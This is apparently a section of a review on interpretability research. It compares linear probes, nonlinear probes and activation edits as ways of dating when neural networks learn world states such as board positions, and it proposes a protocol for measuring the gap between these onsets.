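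Whether reading or editing has the earlier onset depends on the criterion. If onset means that half of the intersections pass, the onset for editing is step 3,000. For reading, it is also step 3,000 if an intersection needs 50% accuracy to pass, but step 10,000 if it needs 90%. If 80% of the intersections have to pass, the onset for reading is step 3,000 at 50% accuracy and step 30,000 at 90%, and the onset for editing is step 200,000. The clearest result is that editing kept improving long after reading had levelled off. Between steps 45,000 and 300,000, the share of intersections read with 90% accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, while the share edited successfully rose by 21.

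Early success with edits is hard to interpret. At step 50, edits produced the right move in 31% of cases on average, compared with 14% without an edit, although the decoder recognized almost no intersections. At that step, the intersection directions differed almost entirely along one dimension, which is not enough to place the taxi at one of thousands of points, so the edits must have changed the choice of move in some cruder way. Repeating the random-intersection control at each checkpoint would show how much of the early success came from this cruder effect.

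An intervention can also become less effective as the model improves. In another test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a move, and checked whether the next intersection's direction grew. The correct direction was among the five that grew most in 59.3% of cases at step 30,000 but only 32.2% at step 300,000. Over the same period, the accuracy of linear probes for the next intersection rose from 72.4% to 82.6%. The inserted direction replaced only one past position, and the model normally draws on several, so the researchers suggest that the test became less suitable as the model's methods changed.

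The ride scores are also easy to misread, because one illegal move makes the whole ride a failure. A model that chose a legal move 94% of the time would complete only about 2% of 60-move rides without a mistake. The model could therefore have been using its early spatial information at step 1,500, even though its score was near 3%.

In the large, fully trained model, a readable position can still fail to control the output. On long test rides, the decoder found the right intersection 99% of the time, yet the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of the rides. Strengthening the correct intersection's direction after every move raised the share of fully legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%. The correct direction was present but sometimes too weak compared with those of other intersections. A decoder needs only a small margin to pick the right answer, but later layers may need a stronger signal.

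These are the most detailed measurements of use during training, but they come from one run. The researchers read the position only with linear methods, so it is unknown when a nonlinear probe could first have read it.

### Hex: playing well before the probes succeed

An older study, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022), found that behaviour improved before probe accuracy did. It examined 21 checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent that learned Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. AlphaZero has a network that proposes moves and a tree search that tries out possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to propose the moves that the search selects.

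The researchers chose nine patterns that people teach to new players. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them. If the opponent takes one, the player takes the other. For each pattern, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish boards with the pattern from boards without it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry of the game. They also built boards on which the agent could win only by completing the pattern.

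The search began to pass these tests about halfway through training, before the network could pass them without search. For most patterns, behaviour also reached a 5% improvement over its starting value before probe accuracy did. A simple explanation is that tree search can find the second cell of a bridge by trying it, even if the network has no representation of bridges. The network then gradually learns to propose the same move without searching.

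A nonlinear probe might have reversed this order. The agent's input is the complete board, and a pattern is a combination of occupied and empty cells, so a probe with a wide enough hidden layer could detect it from the input before the agent was trained. The late linear onset is consistent with the network learning the patterns late, but the main experiments included no nonlinear probes for comparison. Lovering and colleagues also didn't edit the activations, so we don't know whether the agent's moves depended on the information the probes detected.

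### Steering a language model towards anger

Language models can also show a behaviour before a linear edit can produce it. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with about seven billion weights, taken 15,000 steps apart. They gave each checkpoint pairs of short scenarios, one that would make a person angry and one that would cause another emotion. They used the main direction in which the activations differed as a steering vector and added it to ten of the later layers. ChatGPT then rated how angry the model's text was.

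Adding the vector had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the ratings rose sharply. Before then, the model could already write angry text when prompted. Steering towards fear also began to work fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and had less effect. The steering vectors for anger hardly matched the activations before 48% of training, but matched them well in the higher layers after 68%.

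The gap may partly reflect the method. The researchers multiplied every vector by 40 at every checkpoint, which could be too weak or too strong at some of them. In the taxi run, by contrast, the edits stayed close in size to the activations from step 700 onwards. ChatGPT also used the final chat model's steered output as its example of a score of 10, which may have favoured later checkpoints whose writing was more similar. The checkpoints were also briefly fine-tuned before the tests, so the 68% figure doesn't describe the original models exactly.

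She and colleagues didn't try nonlinear methods. Before the 68% point, the model could have represented anger nonlinearly, or along a linear direction that their method missed. Anger is also a property of style rather than a hidden world state with a correct answer, so its timing may not carry over to boards or maps.

### Which order is guaranteed?

Once a network's output depends on the state, its activations must contain information about the state, so the best possible probe will detect it by the time the network begins to use it. Even the best linear probe might detect it later, because a transformer's own MLPs have hidden layers and can combine activations in the same way as a nonlinear probe. The network may also give correct outputs before it uses the state, if it can get the right answer by a shortcut, as it may late in Othello games.

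The taxi and Hex results are consistent with this, but they don't include the nonlinear onset. Jin and Rinard tracked nonlinear probes throughout the training of their Karel model, but they didn't edit its activations. So none of these studies tested whether a network was using the state while only a nonlinear probe could read it.

A researcher could test this by applying Li and colleagues' gradient edits at every checkpoint. Suppose a nonlinear probe reads the Othello board with 95% accuracy at step 10,000, and no linear probe does so until step 40,000. If edits through the nonlinear probe already make the network predict moves that are legal on the edited board at step 10,000, the network is using the information in a nonlinear form or finishing the calculation in its later layers. If the edits start to work only at step 40,000, the probe was probably computing the board from information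 that the network had not yet learned to combine. A failed edit would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because later layers can undo a change and the probe's gradient may not follow a direction that the network uses.

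## Which onset should count?

Which onset should count depends on what the researcher wants to date. A nonlinear probe with a good control gives the best estimate of when the state becomes recoverable, a linear probe shows when it becomes explicit, and edits to the activations show when the network's output starts to depend on it. Researchers have defended each of these as the right measure in general, mostly in debates about trained language models. The usual argument for linear probes is that networks themselves read linearly, which is true of a transformer's output layer but not of most of the network.

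### The case for the strongest probe

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. Any probe's loss sets a lower limit on how much information the activations contain:

I(label; activations) ≥ H(label) − the probe's loss

Here H(label) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. If it is 1.5 bits and a linear probe has a loss of 0.9 bits, the activations contain at least 0.6 bits of information about the label. If an MLP reduces the loss to 0.2 bits, they contain at least 1.3 bits, and the linear probe missed more than half of that. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied that there is no information-theoretic distinction between the two.

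In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) also used information theory to defend the distinction. They showed that Hewitt and Liang's random labels and the control that Pimentel and colleagues proposed instead have the same error, apart from terms that don't affect the choice of probe. Later that year, Pimentel and three co-authors argued in *Pareto Probing* against judging a probe by its accuracy alone, and proposed weighing accuracy against complexity.

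The advice fails for onset times if taken literally, since a probe of unlimited capacity has an onset of step 0. But the worry behind it is sound, because a weak probe can date the state too late. If a large, well-trained probe fails at a checkpoint, that is much better evidence than a weak probe's failure that the state isn't there in any practical sense.

### The case for a linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio made the classic argument for linear probes in 2016. According to the summary in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022), they argued that a network's purpose is to make information linearly separable for its final layer, so probes should be linear too. A linear probe can also do less of the computation itself.

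Linear probes have a practical advantage as well, which Nanda and colleagues point out. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear probe's score splits into one contribution from each part of the network:

w · x = w · (token vector) + w · (first layer's output) + w · (second layer's output) + …

A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each layer, so if the score rises between two checkpoints, a researcher can see which layer's contribution grew. A product of two activations can't be split by layer in this way, because multiplying two sums gives terms that mix the outputs of different layers.

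Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a mathematical justification for linear probes that also supports some nonlinear ones. They prove that if two models of the same width give identical output scores for every input, then under standard conditions an invertible affine map turns one model's final activations into the other's. A family of probes should therefore be able to detect the same properties before and after such a map. They also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that its probes are the weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of functions. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to some chosen degree.

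Linear probes have degree 1. Degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, and absolute colour in Othello needs just one such product:

score = (v₁ · x)(v₂ · x)

where v₁ picks out the disc's owner and v₂ the player to move. A full degree-2 polynomial in 512 activations has 131,841 coefficients, but this one needs only the 1,024 weights in v₁ and v₂. On a task that required comparing two tokens, Lee and Kondor found that probes with a single product beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC in Pythia models of several sizes.

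The theorem doesn't rule out MLP probes, because it covers only families of probes that form a linear space. MLPs with 128 hidden units and constant terms keep their form under an affine map, but they don't form a linear space because the sum of two can need 256 hidden units.

Researchers disagree about how often networks use nonlinear codes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose "onion" representations are clearly nonlinear. But it also reports that, as of 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to have a nonlinear representation of a variable that affects its output.

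### What later layers can read

Alain and Bengio's argument holds for the output layer. Apart from normalization, the score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of the activations after the last layer, so the output layer has the same limit as a linear probe. If those activations hold a (the owner of a disc) and b (the player to move) along separate directions, the score for a move can't rise when a and b match and fall when they differ.

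Other parts of the network can use the product. An attention head decides how much position j should draw on position i by comparing two projections:

attention score = (Kxᵢ) · (Qxⱼ)

K and Q are learned matrices. Both projections are linear, but the score is their product, so if K picks out a and Q picks out b, the score is ab. A head can also attend to its own position, and then both facts come from the same vector. If the only other position has a score of 0, the head gives its own position a weight of 0.73 when a and b match and 0.27 when they differ. If it copies a 1 from its own position and a 0 from the other, it writes that weight into the stream, where a linear probe can read it.

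An MLP can compute the product more directly, as |a + b| − 1, using only two ReLU neurons per square. Converting the whole Othello board to absolute colours would take 128 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing artificial neural networks* that most transformations between layers in language models are nonlinear, so a linear probe doesn't represent them faithfully. A state that only a nonlinear probe can read after layer 5 may therefore be fully usable by layer 6, although the same code would be useless to the output if it appeared after the last layer. How much a linear onset reveals about usability depends on how close the probe is to the output.

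The 2022 paper by Pimentel and colleagues turns this into a rule that a probe should have the same structure as the part of the network that reads the activations. Their main example was a probe built like an attention head and trained to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. It extracted up to 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits from BERT, while a more restricted probe with identical key and query matrices (K = Q) extracted only 23. But none of BERT's own attention heads produced weights that looked much like grammatical trees. A probe of this kind gives an upper limit on how much information a component extracts.

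The rule suggests that the usual nonlinear probes for Othello are too large. They have 128 hidden units for each of 64 squares, or 8,192 in total, which is four times as many as the network's next MLP has. Probes with 32 hidden units per square would match that MLP in size.

### The case for counting only causal use

Onset can instead be dated from when the network first uses the information, which interventions test by measuring what later layers use rather than what they could use. If the aim is to explain a network's behaviour, information that it never uses is irrelevant. But researchers must still choose how flexible the edit should be, and even linear edits can connect unrelated directions. Sutter and colleagues concluded in 2026 that a genuine representation must pass an intervention test, but that passing is not enough to show that a representation is genuine.

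They also found a way to recognize some false successes by moving activations to many points on a two-dimensional plane and recording the output at each one. For a genuine feature (whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural), the unedited activations already lay in the region that produced the matching verb form. For the spurious features, the unedited activations all lay where moving them had no effect on the output, and the direction that separated the two classes was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output.

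A purely causal criterion also excludes any period in which the network represents the state without using it. That period matters to someone who wants early warning of an ability.

### Letting the question decide

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe should depend on the research goal. To find out whether a property is predictable from the activations, a researcher can use a probe of any complexity. To find out whether the network could use the property, the researcher should use a probe that imitates the component that would read it. If the question is how the network organizes the information, success with a simpler probe is a more interesting finding.

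This is the most reasonable of the four positions, but with several onsets to choose from, researchers could pick their question after seeing the curves. Ivanova and colleagues ask for explicit goals, and a checkpoint study should also fix its main onset and criterion in advance.

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions a few studies in which more complex probes scored higher but showed similar relative trends. If the same is true during training, the order in which a network learns several properties could be more reliable than the onset of any one of them, because the order would depend less on the choice of probe.

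### Criteria for a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out conditions that apply to linear and nonlinear probes alike. All three had worked on the original Othello-GPT paper. Their definition compares two routes from the world to a simplified model of it:

φ(world) = g(f₁(α(world)))

In Othello, the world is a game in progress. On the left, φ maps the game directly to the board. On the right, α turns the game into a list of moves, f₁ is the part of the network that turns the moves into activations, and g is the probe. The network contains a model of the board if both sides give the same board, at least approximately.

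With no limits on g, almost any network would qualify, so researchers have to choose a class of simple functions beforehand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give three examples: linear functions, the value of a single neuron, and MLPs with a limited number of neurons. They require φ to be simple as well, or at least something a person can understand. Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

- A world model is learned only if no comparably simple function can produce it from the network's input. Language models, for example, hold a linear map of where places are, but statistics on which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so the map may not count as learned.
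- It is emergent only if no comparably simple function can produce it from the network's output. A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising. "Emergent" doesn't mean that the model appears suddenly.
- It is causal if it determines the output, or at least some aspect of the output that varies.

These criteria set a different baseline for each onset but don't determine which onset should count. A linear probe must outperform a linear function of the moves, and an MLP probe must outperform an MLP that takes the moves as input. If the input and the activations differ too much in size for a fair comparison, the paper suggests using a random network as the control. A researcher could apply the conditions at every checkpoint and treat the first checkpoint that meets them all as the onset of a world model. The researcher would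 still have to decide how good the approximation must be, and the paper notes that opinions on this vary widely.

### Which onset suits which purpose

| Question | Measurement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| When does the state become recoverable? | Nonlinear probe compared with a matched control | Too early if the control is too weak |
| When does it become explicit? | Linear probe with the labels that fit best | Too late if the labels don't fit |
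| When does it drive behaviour? | Edits compared with no edit | Too early if the edits work in some cruder way, too late if they are badly aimed |
| When would a cheap monitor work? | Linear probe on realistic inputs | Too early if the criterion ignores false alarms |

A monitor is a probe that runs alongside a model in use and raises an alarm when it detects something, such as a harmful request. Linear monitors are attractive because they add almost no compute. Accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor if the target is rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor correctly classifies 95% of harmful inputs and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about one harmless input in 1,000. The onset for monitoring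 could therefore come long after a linear probe reaches 95% accuracy.

A monitor's labels also depend on what its user needs to know, even if the network stores that information in other terms. A monitor that had to report black and white discs could still do so by multiplying the scores of two linear probes, one for whether a disc belongs to the player to move and one for which colour that player is. It could work as soon as both scores were accurate, even if a single linear probe for colour never succeeded.

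### A protocol for measuring the gap

To find out why two onsets differ, a researcher needs all of these measurements from the same training runs. They build on each other, so the order matters:

1. **Test several kinds of label.** Fit both probes with each kind on the final checkpoint and at least one earlier one, in case the network changes its code. Ivanova and colleagues also recommend predicting the activations from the labels, because two sets of labels can be equally easy to decode while one explains more of the activations.
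2. **Fit probes of increasing capacity.** At each checkpoint, train a linear probe and MLPs with, say, 2, 8, 32 and 128 hidden units, with enough data for the largest.
3. **Run a control at every checkpoint.** Give it the same capacity and the same amount of data as the probe it accompanies.
4. **Report two onsets for each probe.** One should use a fixed threshold and the other half of the probe's own rise. Give both as ranges between neighbouring checkpoints.
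5. **Add an intervention curve.** Edit the activations at each checkpoint and subtract the success rate without an edit.
6. **Repeat the run with several random seeds.** Calculate the gap within each run before averaging.

The first step works well in Othello. Suppose one activation equals a, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The relative label predicts it perfectly. The absolute colour is ab, where b is +1 or −1 depending on the player to move. Multiplying the colour by a gives b, which averages zero if both players move equally often. If "mine" and "yours" are also equally common, colour is uncorrelated with the activation, so a linear prediction from colour explains none of its variation. The prediction has to be linear because a flexible function given the colour and the player to move could reconstruct a.

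The taxi model shows why the fifth step matters. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, edits to the taxi's position first succeeded in more than half of cases, on average, at training step 1,500. But at that checkpoint, the model made the move the edit was meant to produce 10% of the time without any edit. If we subtract each checkpoint's no-edit rate from its success rate, the result first exceeds 50% at training step 3,000. The no-edit rate had fallen to 0.4% by training step 10,000, so the correction mainly affects the early checkpoints.

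A single run like this one can't show how much the onsets vary between runs. With several runs, comparing the probes within each run can reveal a gap that pooling the onsets would hide. Suppose the nonlinear onsets in three runs are steps 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000, and the linear onsets are 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000. The two ranges overlap, but the gap is 6,000 steps in every run.

### Diagnosing an invented set of results

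The table shows how the measurements could distinguish between the explanations. Each column lists the onsets for an invented network, in thousands of steps. The thresholds are 90% for probe accuracy, 10 percentage points for the lead over the control, and 50% for the success rate of edits after subtracting the rate without edits. The half-rise onsets use the best labels.

| Measurement | A | B | C | D | E |
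|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, original labels | none | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nonlinear probe, original labels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear probe, best labels | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nonlinear probe, best labels | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear probe, half-rise | 8 | 35 | 35 | 8 | 35 |
| Nonlinear probe, half-rise | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nonlinear probe's lead over its control | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
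| Edits through the nonlinear probe | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

In network A, changing the labels makes the gap disappear, so the labels cause it. In network B, the nonlinear probe is probably computing part of the state itself. It scores 90% at step 10,000, but the control does nearly as well until step 40,000, and edits don't work before then.

Network C is the strongest case for linearization. By step 10,000, the nonlinear probe clearly beats its control and its edits change the output as expected, but the linear probe needs another 30,000 steps. Later layers could be finishing the calculation at first, with earlier layers taking over during training. B and C couldn't be distinguished by probe capacity alone, because in both networks the smallest probe that reaches 90% might shrink from 32 hidden units to none.

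In network D, both probes have the same half-rise onset, so the linear information appears at the same time as the rest. It is weaker or noisier at first, and the linear probe takes longer to reach 90%.

Network E may hold the state for 30,000 steps before using it, or it may use the state all along in a way that the edits fail to change. Trying other layers and editing directions at step 10,000 could settle the question if one of them works, but if they all fail, both explanations remain possible.
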